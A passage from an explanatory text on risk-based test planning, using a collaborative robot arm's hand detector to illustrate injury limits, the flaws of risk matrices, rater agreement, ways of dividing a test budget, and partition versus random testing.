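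For robots that share a workspace with people, engineers can measure severity more directly. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives force and pressure limits for 29 places on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and that even slight injuries are unacceptable. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq gives 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, as the maximum force for finger contact. Pressure needs its own limit because an edge concentrates the force. A force of 140 newtons exerts 20 newtons per square centimetre when spread over seven square centimetres, but 280 when applied to half a square centimetre.

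DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how to test against these limits. The tester fixes a measuring device where the hand would be, with a spring as stiff as a hand, and lets the robot hit it. The robot fails if it exceeds either limit. The test distinguishes between a bump, where the body can recoil, and clamping, where it is trapped against something solid.

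A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the moving arm has an effective mass *m* of 10 kilograms and hits at a speed *v* of 0.5 metres per second. DGUV's spring for a hand has a stiffness *k* of 75,000 newtons per metre. If the spring absorbs all the arm's energy and the motors stop pushing, then

½mv² = F²/2k

F = v√(mk) ≈ 433 newtons

That is the peak force on a trapped hand. A free 0.6-kilogram hand would be knocked away and absorb much less energy, so the same calculation gives only about 103 newtons. In both cases, halving the speed halves the force. A test that records only the arm's speed would miss the fourfold difference in force between the two cases.

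The limits are partly provisional. Some come from volunteer studies, but others come from the literature and had not been verified, according to a presentation by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute. The institute later tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure probe and calculated limits for all 29 places (Fraunhofer IFF, 2021).

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the previously separate requirements for collaborative robots, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete application. The British edition of Part 2, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), has a clause on assessing the risk of contact between moving parts and operators. The complete application is the right level for estimating severity, because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and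 dangerous with a screwdriver.

### From impact speed to injury

Classes have sharp edges. If a table moves a collision from S2 to S3 at 40 kilometres an hour, impacts at 39 and 41 fall into different classes although they would do much the same damage. An *injury-risk curve* avoids this by giving the probability of a certain injury at each impact speed. Researchers usually fit the curve to records of past accidents. A hypothetical one for serious injury to a pedestrian might be

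P(serious injury | v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − 60)/10))

with *v* in kilometres per hour. It gives about 5% at 30, 12% at 40, 27% at 50 and 50% at 60. The steepness of the curve means that testers should convert each run's speed into a probability before averaging. One impact at 30 and another at 60 give an average probability of about 27%, but their average speed of 45 gives only 18%.

The curve completes the chain from situation to harm. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian stepping into the road once every 10,000 kilometres, fails to brake in time on one such occasion in 1,000, and then hits the pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour. The expected number of serious injuries is

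10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 0.27 = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per kilometre

or 27 per billion kilometres. Each factor can come from a different source, and an error in any of them carries straight through to the result. The curve deserves as much suspicion as the others. Minor collisions often go unreported, which makes low speeds look more dangerous than they are, and a curve fitted mostly to healthy adults would understate the danger to an 80-year-old.

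### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

Many teams have only ranks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity but multiply them anyway. This can put two hazards in the wrong order, as the following hypothetical example shows.

| Hazard | Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Product of ranks | Probability | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

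A's expected harm is a hundred times B's, but multiplying the ranks makes B the larger risk. This method treats severity 5 as 2.5 times as bad as severity 2, when the harm is 10,000 times as great.

A *risk matrix*, which replaces the product with a coloured grid of likelihood and severity, has the same problem. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

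Rating hazards by whether their probability and harm are high can put them in the wrong order. Suppose both are scored from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "high". A hazard that is high on one scale rates "medium", and a hazard that is high on neither rates "low". Suppose also that the probability and harm of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.65 and harm 0.1 rates medium, although its expected harm is only 0.065. One with probability 0.4 and harm 0.35 rates low, although its expected harm is 0.14. Every hazard rated low in this set is a larger risk than every hazard rated medium. It is common in practice for more probable hazards to be less harmful, according to the project-management blog Eight to Late (2009). Safety engineering probably encourages this pattern, since engineers tend to remove any hazard that is both frequent and severe.

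Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A US military risk matrix would rate the weekly leak higher, although the frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. This ranking is wrong if only the total matters. But if the ground can absorb an ounce at a time while ten pounds at once would reach a stream, the matrix may have the order right, because total fuel lost would then be a poor measure of harm.

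Adding ranks, as ISO 26262 in effect does, is easier to defend. If each step on every scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, adding the ranks orders the products correctly, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The controllability classes roughly fit this, since the share of people unable to avoid harm rises from at most 1% to at most 10% and then to more than 10%. For severity, adding ranks involves an ethical judgement that test data cannot settle. If controllability is equal, a fatal hazard that arises once a month gets the same level as a severe-injury hazard that arises on almost every drive.

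### The case for rough scales

Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions, but rough scales still have practical advantages. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, acknowledges Cox's criticisms but finds matrices very effective for getting quick results in a workshop. A team can rate 40 hazards in an afternoon. If a robot programmer rates a trapped hand as mild and a safety officer rates it as severe, they have to explain why, and may discover that only one of them knew about a metal fixture behind the conveyor.

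Teams also often lack the data for anything finer. If a team's estimate of a failure rate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, recording a class that spans a factor of ten instead of a figure such as 0.0037 loses little information. Hazards A and B were reversed because the calculation treated ranks as quantities. A team can avoid this by giving each class a numerical range, such as one failure in 100 to 1,000 uses, and calculating with the ranges. If the ranges for two hazards overlap heavily, the estimates don't justify ranking one above the other.

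### Do raters agree?

A ranking is of limited use if another team would rank the same hazards differently. Khastgir and colleagues tested whether groups agree, using twelve car-safety practitioners, eight of them specialists in ISO 26262. In three groups, the practitioners rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour. For the pod running into a pedestrian or cyclist, one group initially chose A and another chose C. After some members changed groups, two groups chose C and the third chose QM, three levels lower. Exposure ratings also varied widely, though the researchers had expected the groups to choose E4 almost without question.

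The researchers then gave the groups rules for deriving severity and controllability from speeds, distances and the time before a collision. All three groups still disagreed about both events in the next round. They converged on A for the other event, unintended braking, only after members had changed groups again. Controllability ratings became more varied with the rules, possibly because the groups interpreted the rules differently. Three groups and two events are too few to estimate how large disagreement usually is, but the experiment shows that experts can disagree badly about a simple vehicle.

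Raters seem to agree more when they answer narrow questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people filled in 21 separate ratings for each threat without choosing an overall level. A formula turned their answers into severity bands, which matched the original rater's in 92.5% of cases. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores in 60% of cases and were within one level in 97%. Most disagreements arose where documents described a safeguard but nothing proved it was in force. Both studies are from computer security, so for physical harm they support the approach more than the exact figures.

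The two engineers who checked each case for Wu and colleagues agreed on about 90% of the annotations. They had trained on borderline examples and were reviewing existing assessments, which is easier than rating cases from scratch. The researchers also had nine language models rate the cases. The best scored only 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common integrity levels equal weight. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of level A, B and C cases that they dismissed as QM, a dangerous error, from 15% to 41%. The models included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since superseded, so newer ones may do better.

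More precise wording cannot resolve every disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. A single rater's reliability for severity of harm was 0.19, where 1 means that ratings reflect only real differences between responses. The experts differed systematically because they held different views of what an AI should do in such conversations, so averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. Averaging works better when errors are random, and *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) found that pooling the widely varying rankings of 39 experts gave a more consistent result.

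A sensible procedure is to have people rate alone first, then compare their reasons and record the spread of ratings. If the ratings for a trapped hand range from S1 to S3, the disagreement is a reason to measure the contact force. Agreement doesn't prove that ratings are accurate, because four engineers who have never seen anyone wear gloves at the bench may all rate the exposure as negligible.

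### When severity should come first

Expected harm lets many small injuries outweigh one death. If a team scores a bruise as 1 and a death as 10,000, then 10,001 bruises count as worse than a death. Many people would reject that, and for harms that cannot be reversed or compensated, a team may prefer to rank hazards by severity first and use likelihood only to order them within each severity class. DGUV's guidance similarly forbids contact with the eyes and larynx, however rarely a worker leans that far forward.

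Severity should also take priority when the likelihood is mostly a guess. Suppose 50 independent test runs for hazard A produce no failures. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 6%, so its expected harm could be 600 instead of the estimated 10. For hazard B, even a failure on every use would raise the expected harm only from 0.1 to 1. The same error in likelihood changes the expected harm far more for a severe hazard than for a mild one, which is a reason to test the severe hazard even when everyone believes it is improbable.

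Rating severity by the worst imaginable outcome makes the ranking useless. Almost any failure at motorway speed could kill someone, and so could a dropped bracket in unlikely enough circumstances. If every failure is in the top severity class, only likelihood can separate them. Teams therefore need to rate the worst outcome that could credibly follow from a failure, and write down the steps that lead to it. For the bracket, that outcome might be a bruised foot. For a robot arm that doesn't slow down near a trapped hand, it is a crushed hand, and a low likelihood rating should not be enough to push the test for that failure to the bottom of the list.

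## How should a limited test budget be divided?

Estimates of likelihood and severity rank the hazards, but a team still has to decide how many of its 1,000 runs to give each one. The best division depends on the team's aim. It may want to find as many faults as it can, where a *fault* is the defect behind a group of failures, such as the detector's weakness with gloves. Or it may want to remove as much expected harm as possible before the arm goes into service, or to measure how often the arm fails.

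Testers can find and fix many faults without making a system much safer. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, describe a program with many faults that users almost never trigger. Testers who are good at exposing those faults will repair one after another, but the program will fail in use about as often as before. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

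A manager can also set a target instead of a budget. *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) covers both problems for software, minimizing the remaining faults for a given effort and minimizing the effort for a given number of remaining faults.

### Rules that follow the ranking

The simplest rule is to work down the risk ranking until the budget runs out. This requires only the order of the risks, but any risk the team doesn't reach gets no tests.

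Dividing test runs in proportion to risk avoids a sharp cutoff, since an item with half the risk of another gets half as many runs. Some testers give the riskiest items an even larger share. *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing* (2021) divides an automatic test generator's time among classes, which are units of program code. The time for each class depends exponentially on its predicted defect score, so a few highly suspect classes get most of it. Every class also gets a minimum amount of time, because otherwise the generator might have too little time to find anything in moderately suspect classes.

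A team can instead set the depth of testing by risk class. In PRISMA, a method that the European research project VALU3S describes, testers sort risks into four levels and use a different test approach for each. High-risk areas might get more reviews or stricter criteria for ending the tests. At the bench, the team could derive those criteria from the rule of three. It needs 30 clean runs if it can tolerate a bruising failure in one run in ten, but 3,000 if it can tolerate a crushing failure only once in 1,000 runs. That is three times the whole budget, so the team knows before it starts that testing alone cannot show that crushing failures are that rare.

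### A worked example

Suppose the team has narrowed the bench down to three situations and measures severity in working days lost. The expected harm per reach, *h*, is the product of the other three numbers in each row.

| Situation | Exposure | Failure probability per run, *p* | Severity | Expected harm, *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand in the open | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Gloved hand | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.009 |
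| Hand behind a metal fixture | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.05 |

Suppose also that each situation has one fault, that a single failure reveals it, and that the team then repairs it completely. The chance that a fault escapes *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average

expected harm left = Σ h(1 − p)ⁿ

Frankl and colleagues use the same kind of sum, without the severities, for a program's failure probability after testing and repair.

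The formula also shows how much the next run is worth. If a situation has already had *n* runs, one more removes an average of

h · p · (1 − p)ⁿ

A *greedy* rule gives each run to the situation where one more run currently has the largest value. Because that value only falls as a situation receives more runs, the rule produces the best possible split for every budget. The starting values are 0.0025 for the fixture, 0.00009 for gloves and 0.0000009 for bare hands, so the first 65 runs go to the fixture. Gloves get their first run at number 66, and bare hands get theirs at number 615.

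The next table compares the rules. Each split lists bare hands, gloves and the fixture, in that order. Before any testing, the expected harm is 0.0599 working days per reach.

| Rule | Split of 30 runs | Harm left | Split of 1,000 runs | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in use | 27/3/0 | 0.060 | 900/90/10 | 0.034 |
| Even | 10/10/10 | 0.039 | 333/333/334 | 0.0010 |
| Risk-proportional | 0/5/25 | 0.023 | 15/150/835 | 0.0029 |
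| Cut-off after the riskiest | 0/0/30 | 0.021 | 0/0/1,000 | 0.0099 |
| Greedy (best possible) | 0/0/30 | 0.021 | 346/493/161 | 0.0007 |

With 30 runs, dividing them in proportion to risk leaves less harm than dividing them evenly, and testing only the fixture leaves the least. The even split becomes better than the proportional one at about 190 runs, and at 1,000 runs the proportional split leaves almost three times as much harm as the even one.

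The best split of 1,000 runs gives the fewest, 161, to the riskiest situation, behind the fixture. Testing exposes the fault there early because it causes a failure in one run in 20. 59 runs are enough to expose it with 95% probability, and after 161 the chance that it is still hidden is about one in 3,900. The risk-proportional split uses another 674 runs there, nearly all of them after the team has found and repaired the fault. Reaching the same 95% probability takes 299 runs for gloves and 2,995 for bare hands. Even under the best split, bare hands account for about 90% of the remaining harm, because their fault, though mild, is hard to catch.

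Risk at the start of testing is therefore a good guide to placing the first run but a poor one for the 500th. Frankl and colleagues reached a similar result for failure probability. A tester with a single test should concentrate on the fault that causes the most failures in use. As the number of tests grows, more of the effort should go to faults that cause fewer failures.

### What the example takes for granted

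The most important assumption is that the team knows *p*. If the true failure probability behind the fixture is 0.005, a tenth of the estimate, the fault is less harmful but harder to find, and 161 runs miss it 45% of the time. The supposedly best split then leaves 0.0029 working days per reach, about the same as the risk-proportional one, while an even split leaves 0.0019. The greedy rule assigns so few runs behind the fixture that it has little margin for error in *p*.

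The example also assumes perfect repairs and separate faults. Frankl and colleagues make the same assumptions about conventional software but admit that these are often unrealistic. Two programmers may respond to the same failure with different changes, which fix the program for different sets of inputs. Repairing the hand detector usually means retraining it, which may only halve its miss rate for gloves, so a team should reserve some runs to retest repaired situations.

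Finally, the runs must be independent, so the 161 behind the fixture should vary the hand, its position and the light.

### When nobody knows the failure probabilities

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, divide tests without assuming that *p* is known. They estimate the failure probability from the tests themselves. After *t* tests without a failure, the estimate is 1/(2 + t), which comes from the same reasoning as the success-rate formula that Herd and colleagues use. If *w* is a situation's exposure multiplied by its severity, the estimated risk is

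Σ w / (2 + t)

and the split that minimises it makes *t* + 2 proportional to √w. A situation with 100 times the exposure and severity therefore gets about ten times the tests. The square root appears because each further clean test lowers the estimate by less than the one before.

At the bench, *w* is 0.9 for bare hands, 0.9 for gloves and 1 for the fixture. The rule divides 1,000 runs almost evenly, into about 327, 328 and 345. The first 65 runs of the worked example strongly favoured the fixture, largely because *p* was known to be high there. A team without that knowledge has much less reason to favour the fixture.

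The same formula gives the smallest number of tests that can meet a risk limit. The team needs 834 runs without a failure to bring the estimated risk down to 0.01 working days per reach, and about 8,390 to bring it down to 0.001. These figures are conservative because the estimate starts from a failure probability of one half in every situation.

Haensel and colleagues also adjust the division when the operational profile changes. In a physics simulation, they moved self-driving cars from one city to another and tested how the cars would cope with a burst tyre. They divided the driving into 200 categories of situation and sent new tests only to categories that had become more common. A fixed allowance of 200 extra tests, on top of an initial 1.8 million, kept the estimated risk below its limit only temporarily. Adding more tests whenever the estimate passed the limit corrected this. The factory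 could likewise adjust its division if it made gloves compulsory, since its evidence about bare hands would then concern a rare situation.

One run can also reduce uncertainty about several risk items. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) describes a method that counts passes and failures for each class of test and prioritizes new tests that most reduce the expected loss. A run with a gloved hand behind the fixture in low sun could add to three counts. If it fails, though, the team will need simpler runs to find out which condition was responsible.

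### Exploring and exploiting

When estimates come from the tests, a team chooses at every step whether to *exploit* what it knows, by returning to situations that have already produced failures or near misses, or to *explore* situations it has hardly tried. If it only exploits, it may spend the whole budget around the first weakness it finds, while exploring all the time is little better than splitting the budget evenly.

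*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), which concerns automated driving, scores each region of the test space for exploration and for exploitation, and keeps the two scores at a similar scale. Too much weight on exploration slows the search, but the method allows this for the sake of coverage. To keep the search from getting trapped in one area, it also uses a formula that compresses the differences between exploitation scores. A region with one hundredth of the highest exploitation score still gets a third of the top region's priority.

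*Thompson sampling* uses random draws to balance testing situations that appear risky against testing those with few runs. For each situation, it draws a failure probability at random from the range that the passes and failures so far make plausible, and multiplies it by the severity. It then runs the situation with the highest product. A situation with few runs has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high enough to get it another run. After 200 runs without a failure, the range is narrow and close to zero, so the method rarely selects that situation again.

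Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on GPT-4o, a language model that served simulated airline customers. They replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios under different rules for dividing the test budget. They scored the impact of a failure from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. The table shows the impact-weighted failures each rule found, as a share of the greatest possible total.

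| Rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest observed risk, with 10% of choices random | 82% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86% | 90% | 99.7% |

The even split used about a third of its trials on 24 scenarios that never failed in any recording, while Thompson sampling used under 3% of its first 50 trials on them. Thompson sampling also used features such as whether a task involved payment to predict failures in scenarios it had not yet tried, but this helped only in the first 100 trials. The simpler rule came close to Thompson sampling at 50 trials but fell behind at 300, because it kept exploring at the same rate however much it had learned.

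These percentages overstate the benefit for a team that fixes the failures it finds. The score includes every failure, so a scenario that fails ten times is counted ten times, even though all ten failures may have the same cause. Some scenarios had as many as 17 recorded trials, so a few that nearly always failed could account for most of the score at 50 trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. They also warn against treating a scenario as safe because the rule stopped choosing it.

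### The risk left after a clean result

The worked example assumes that every fault exists and that testing reduces harm only by leading to a repair. If all 25 runs behind the fixture passed, the fault would still be there and the harm would still be 0.05. In practice, the team does not know whether a given fault exists, and a clean result is some evidence that the fault is absent.

Stoelinga and Timmer (2009), in *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process*, built this uncertainty into a formal definition. A *test suite* is a set of tests that a team runs together. Its risk is the expected *fault weight* that remains after the system passes it, where the weight of a fault is its severity. For every behaviour σ in the specification, the tester supplies three numbers:

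- w, the severity of getting that behaviour wrong;
- e, the probability that the system implements it wrongly;
- f, the probability that a wrong implementation shows itself in one run.

After *n* correct observations, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the behaviour is still wrong:

e′ = e(1 − f)ⁿ / (e(1 − f)ⁿ + 1 − e)

The risk of the suite is the sum of w · e′ over all behaviours. Suppose the team thinks there is a 30% chance that the detector has the fixture fault, and that the fault would cause a failure in 5% of runs. After 25 runs without a failure, the probability of the fault falls to about 11%. Behaviours that the suite never tests keep their original risk, so testing a small area thoroughly is not enough to make the suite's risk low.

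To find the suite of a given size with the lowest expected risk, Stoelinga and Timmer add one test at a time, always choosing the test that reduces the risk most. They build each test backwards, starting from the best final step for every possible history. The computation grows exponentially with the length of a test, so the method is practical only for short tests.

One example is a drinks machine with an initial risk of 10. In one test, the tester inserts 20 cents and checks the drinks that follow. Running this test twice should lower the risk to 9.16. The best pair of tests lowers it to 8.27. In the first test of that pair, the tester inserts 10 cents, checks for tea, and checks that nothing else follows. In the second, the tester checks that the machine dispenses nothing unprompted and then inserts 10 cents.

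Both tests check the response to the same coin, yet the method gives the second almost as much credit as the first because it treats "10 cents" and "10 cents after a pause" as separate behaviours with independent faults. Most testers would expect a machine that passes one test to pass the other. Stoelinga and Timmer call the independence assumption "quite strict" and defend it as a starting point. The assumption would be doubtful for a neural network, because one gap in the training data can cause misses in many situations, and good results with one kind of glove may reveal little about another.

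### Dividing runs to estimate a failure rate

A team that wants to measure the arm's failure rate should put its runs where the results are most uncertain and count most towards the total. For a situation with exposure *W*, the best number of runs is proportional to

W · √(p(1 − p))

where the square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result. This is *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. If the team wants to estimate expected harm instead, it multiplies each term by the severity.

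Here is how 1,000 runs at the bench should be divided for four different aims, using the failure probabilities from the worked example.

| Aim | Bare hand | Gloved hand | Behind the fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find as many of the three faults as possible | 621 | 291 | 88 |
| Leave the least expected harm after repairs | 346 | 493 | 161 |
| Estimate the overall failure rate | 719 | 226 | 55 |
| Estimate the expected harm per reach | 85 | 266 | 649 |

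The true failure rate here is 0.0023 per reach. With Neyman allocation, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its error) is about 0.0013. With the risk-proportional split of 15/150/835, it is about 0.0074, more than three times the failure rate, because only 15 runs cover 90% of the arm's use. These figures assume that the team weights the results by exposure and does not repair the arm during testing, since a repair would change the failure rate.

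Neyman allocation also depends on the unknown *p*. For AI evaluations, *Position* (2025) proposes running a small pilot in every situation, estimating each standard deviation, and dividing the remaining runs accordingly. But a rare failure may not appear in the pilot. If the pilot included twenty runs with a bare hand, there is a 98% chance that all twenty would pass. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and bare hands would get no further runs.

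In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) measured how much a greedy rule can increase error when it relies on early estimates. They used a program that classified online comments and divided the comments into five equal groups by the program's confidence. With 2,000 comments to check, the ideal division gave 703 to the least confident group. The greedy rule gave that group 1,506, and its mean squared error was about 34 times that of the ideal division. With equal shares, the error was about 1.2 times the ideal. Morikawa and colleagues kept the error within about 8% of the ideal by applying Thompson sampling to the groups' standard deviations. They still recommend a minimum quota for each group, because a division designed for one overall average can neglect a small group that matters for safety.

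The number of tests per component can also be misleading if the system has backup parts. For components that have passed all their tests, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) maximises the number of tests on the least-tested *minimal cutset*. Minimal cutsets are the smallest combinations of components whose joint failure would bring the system down. Suppose the bench has two cameras, either of which is sufficient, and one speed controller. The cutsets are the pair of cameras and the controller alone. Splitting 1,000 tests evenly gives the controller 333. Giving the controller 500 and each camera 250 puts 500 tests on each cutset, which supports a stronger claim about the whole system's reliability.

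### When some tests cost more than others

So far every run has cost the same. If costs differ, the greedy rule should divide the harm each run removes by its cost in euros. Suppose a run behind the fixture costs 20 times as much as the others because it needs a force sensor and two supervisors. The fixture still comes first, but it gets only seven runs, instead of 65, before a run with gloves removes more harm per euro. For estimation, Morikawa and colleagues divide each share by the square root of the cost, so a situation that costs 20 times as much gets between a fifth and a quarter of the runs it would otherwise have.

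Teams often have to choose between a cheap simulation and an expensive physical trial of the same situation. Frankl and colleagues derived a rule for comparing two test methods on a single fault. When each test has a small chance of exposing the fault, the better method is the one with the higher result when that chance is multiplied by the number of tests the budget allows. To match the simulation, a physical trial that costs 40 times as much must therefore be about 40 times as likely to expose the fault.

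Suppose a simulated run costs €1 and a physical one €40, and a fault causes a failure in 1% of simulated runs and 5% of physical ones. For €1,000, the team can buy 1,000 simulated runs, which will almost certainly expose the fault, or 25 physical ones, which have a 72% chance of exposing it. But if oil on the lens causes the fault and the simulator always renders a clean image, no number of simulated runs will expose it. The team should reserve its physical trials for hazards that the simulator cannot reproduce.

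## When does testing by risk find more failures than random testing?

A risk ranking takes effort to produce and may be wrong, while random testing needs no ranking. In theory, testing by risk finds more failures than random testing when failures cluster in a small part of the input space and the team has some idea where. Studies of conventional software have mostly found that tests ordered by risk expose faults sooner than tests in no particular order. However, the clearest results come from artificial faults, which the researchers placed or weighted using the same assumptions they used to produce the ranking.

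### Two tests and a hundred inputs

Suppose a program accepts 100 different inputs and fails on 8 of them. A tester who picks two inputs at random, with repeats allowed, finds at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 0.154

Now suppose the tester splits the inputs into a block of 90 and a block of 10 and picks one input from each. This is *partition testing*. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, give the general formula. If block *i* has a failure rate of θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, then

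P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ · (1 − θ₂)^n₂ · …

If all eight failing inputs are in the small block, its failure rate is 80% and the tester finds a failure with probability 0.80. If all eight are in the large block, its failure rate is 8/90 and the probability is 0.089. The same two tests are five times as likely as random testing to find a failure in the first case and little more than half as likely in the second.

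Risk-based testing is a form of partition testing in which the team gives some blocks more than their share of the tests. Here the small block holds a tenth of the inputs and gets half the tests. The team can justify this with quite a weak hunch. Let *q* be the probability that the failures are in the small block. The split matches random testing when

0.80q + 0.089(1 − q) = 0.154

which gives *q* ≈ 0.09. A team that is 10% sure of its guess already comes out slightly ahead, because a right guess gains about ten times as much as a wrong one loses.

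Relying on a hunch is harder to justify when testers can run more tests and have a better alternative. The next table gives the probability of finding at least one failure with ten tests.

| Division of ten tests | All failures in the small block | All failures in the large block |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 9 in the large block, 1 in the small | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 5 in each | over 0.99 | 0.37 |
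| 1 in the large block, 9 in the small | over 0.99 | 0.09 |

The second row is *proportional sampling*, which gives each block a share of the tests equal to its share of the inputs. Chen and colleagues report a proof that proportional sampling is never less likely than random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. No other way of dividing the tests has that guarantee, so a team that gives extra tests to the blocks it considers risky will do worse than random testing for some arrangements of failures.

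Running five tests in each block beats random testing if the team is at least 31% sure that the failures are in the small block, but to beat proportional sampling the team must be about 49% sure. Comparing a risk ranking only with random testing is therefore a weaker test than comparing it with proportional sampling. In practice, the difference between the two baselines is often small. In one experiment with planted errors that Chen and colleagues describe, the testers divided the inputs into as many equal blocks as there were tests and drew one input from each. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best.

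### Why dividing the inputs is not enough

In simulations that Duran and Ntafos ran in 1984, partition testing, which divides a program's inputs into blocks and tests each block, was only slightly better than random testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) describe the setup in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. The inputs were divided into 25 or 50 blocks, with one test in each. Every block had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise it failed on fewer than 5% of them. Under these conditions, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. Testers had assumed that a systematic method would beat a random one, and a well-known 1979 textbook had called random testing "probably the poorest" way to choose tests.

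Hamlet and Taylor expected to find conditions in which partition testing clearly outperformed random testing. They varied the number of blocks, the number of tests in each and the share of blocks that failed often, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. The gap widened only when they made the failure-prone blocks smaller, so that random tests seldom landed in them. In one such set of runs, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. When block size was not linked to failure rate, the figures were 68% and 58%. They concluded that the advantage comes "only from increased sampling in regions where failures can occur".

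In another simulation, random tests would rarely reach most of the blocks. Partition testing was clearly better if at least one in a hundred of these rarely reached blocks failed on every input, and random testing was better if only one in a thousand did. The same applies to a team that lists 24 unusual situations at the assembly bench, such as a wet glove or a hand holding a torch. Testing each situation is worthwhile if a few of them make the hand detector fail. If none does, those runs would have been better used on ordinary reaches.

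Weyuker and Jeng explained these results mathematically in 1991. According to Chen and colleagues, the pair showed that partition testing works well when it groups failing inputs together, so that at least one block has a high failure rate. When the failing inputs are scattered over blocks that get few tests, partition testing can be many times weaker than random testing. Ideally, the inputs in each block would either all fail or all work, so one test per block would be enough. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* points out that realistic methods only approximate such blocks. For instance, a tester may run every branch of a program once, but some inputs that follow a branch can work while others fail.

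These comparisons treat the failure rates as fixed numbers, but a tester is uncertain about them. In 1999, Gutjahr showed that allowing for this uncertainty favours partition testing. If the tester has no reason to expect one block to fail more often than another, testing each block does at least as well on average as random testing. The hunch that needed to be only 9% likely is an example of the same effect.

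Hamlet and Taylor also make an exception for catastrophic failures. These may be so infrequent that random tests never trigger them, and people discover them in use only when it is too late. Suppose the arm speeds up beside a trapped hand only if the camera restarts at that moment, which happens once in a million reaches. A thousand random runs would almost certainly miss this. An engineer who works back from a crushed hand to its possible causes can restart the camera on purpose and find the fault in one run.

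### How the measure can change the winner

The probability of finding at least one failure is a crude measure, because a method that finds one fault scores the same as a method that finds twenty. Researchers also use the expected number of failures, although many of those failures may come from a single fault. Counting distinct faults avoids this problem, but someone has to work out which failures share a cause.

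When a team will run all its tests anyway, the order still matters, because early results leave more time for repairs. The usual measure of a good order is the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD). For *n* tests and *m* faults,

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

where Tᵢ is the position of the first test that exposes fault *i*. Values near 1 mean that the tests exposed the faults early.

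Suppose ten tests of the robot arm can expose three faults. Two of the faults could bruise a hand and the third could crush it. Running the tests in order A exposes the bruising faults with the first and second tests and the crushing fault with the ninth. Order B exposes the crushing fault with the first test and the bruising faults with the sixth and eighth.

| Measure | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
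| Faults found in the first five tests | 2 | 1 |
| APFD | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| APFD, counting the crushing fault ten times | 0.28 | 0.85 |

Order A scores better on the first two measures, but a team that followed it and ran out of time after eight tests would release an arm that can crush a hand. The severity-weighted measure is the relevant one for risk-based testing, but its result depends on the weights. If the crushing fault had the same weight as a bruising one, order A would score better on this measure too.

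An APFD score also means little unless it is compared with the score of a random order. A random order scores 0.5 on average if only one test can expose each fault, but about 0.75 if three tests can, because one of the three is likely to come up early. Calculating APFD requires a complete list of the faults, which nobody has for a real program, so researchers often plant faults themselves.

### Trials with planted faults

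By 2014, only a few researchers had tried risk-based testing and measured the results. Yoon and Choi ordered the tests of a traffic conflict avoidance system by experts' risk estimates and compared the results with those of an earlier risk-based method. Souza and colleagues ran a small case study outside industry, and their results suggested that risk-based testing directs effort towards the parts of a program most likely to fail.

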